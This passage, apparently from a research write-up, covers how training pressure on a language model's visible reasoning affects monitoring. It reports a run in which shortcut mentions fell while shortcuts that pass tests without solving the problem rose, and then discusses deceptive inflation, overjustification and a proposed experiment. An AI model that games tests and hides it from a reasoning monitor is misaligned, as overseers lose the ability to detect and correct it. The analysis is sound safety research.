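Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers can read it for signs of shortcuts, such as code that passes the tests without solving the problem. But this check may become less reliable if training puts pressure on the reasoning. To estimate this effect, Google analyzed a small existing training run that was not part of any production model.

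Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop.

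The change matters to anyone who takes reasoning that mentions no shortcut as evidence that the solution didn't use one. Suppose that 20% of solutions took a shortcut at first (an invented figure), and that this share rose by a relative 26%, to 25.2%. Among solutions whose reasoning mentioned no shortcut, the share that took one anyway would rise from 2.7% to 10.9%, so a reader who still assumed the earlier rate would underestimate the risk by a factor of four.

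This resembles deceptive inflation, but the figures don't establish it because they include neither an evaluator's ratings nor a true return, so we can't calculate E⁺ or J_obs. Training also changed how often a shortcut left a trace in the text, so applying the theory would require treating the written reasoning as part of the state, as with an agent's other reports about itself.

The check used to measure a model's true return should stay out of the training reward. If developers train the model against a set of tests or a monitor, the results become part of what the model optimizes, and the developers need a new check to measure how much those results overestimate the true return.

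### The missing test of overjustification

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to test overjustification directly in a language model, although Lang and colleagues produced it in a simulation of an agent that installs software. A 2023 experiment by Singhal and colleagues comes close. As Wen and colleagues summarize it, a model trained on a reward learned from upvotes on the website Stack Exchange wrote longer answers of lower quality. The drop in quality would be a loss in J, but the result would be overjustification only if evaluators had underrated the shorter answers and the extra length had reduced this error. Evaluators may instead have mistaken length for quality, in which case E⁺ rose.

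A direct test could use a programming agent with a fixed number of steps to divide between repairing faults and documenting repairs. Researchers would train one copy on feedback from evaluators who see only the documentation, and another on feedback from evaluators who also see the results of a full set of tests. Evaluators would then judge both copies from the documentation alone. Overjustification predicts that the copy trained on the restricted view will have fewer correct repairs rejected but will also make fewer correct repairs. The researchers could then limit how many steps this copy may use for documentation and continue its training. If it then repairs more faults, the documentation was displacing useful work.
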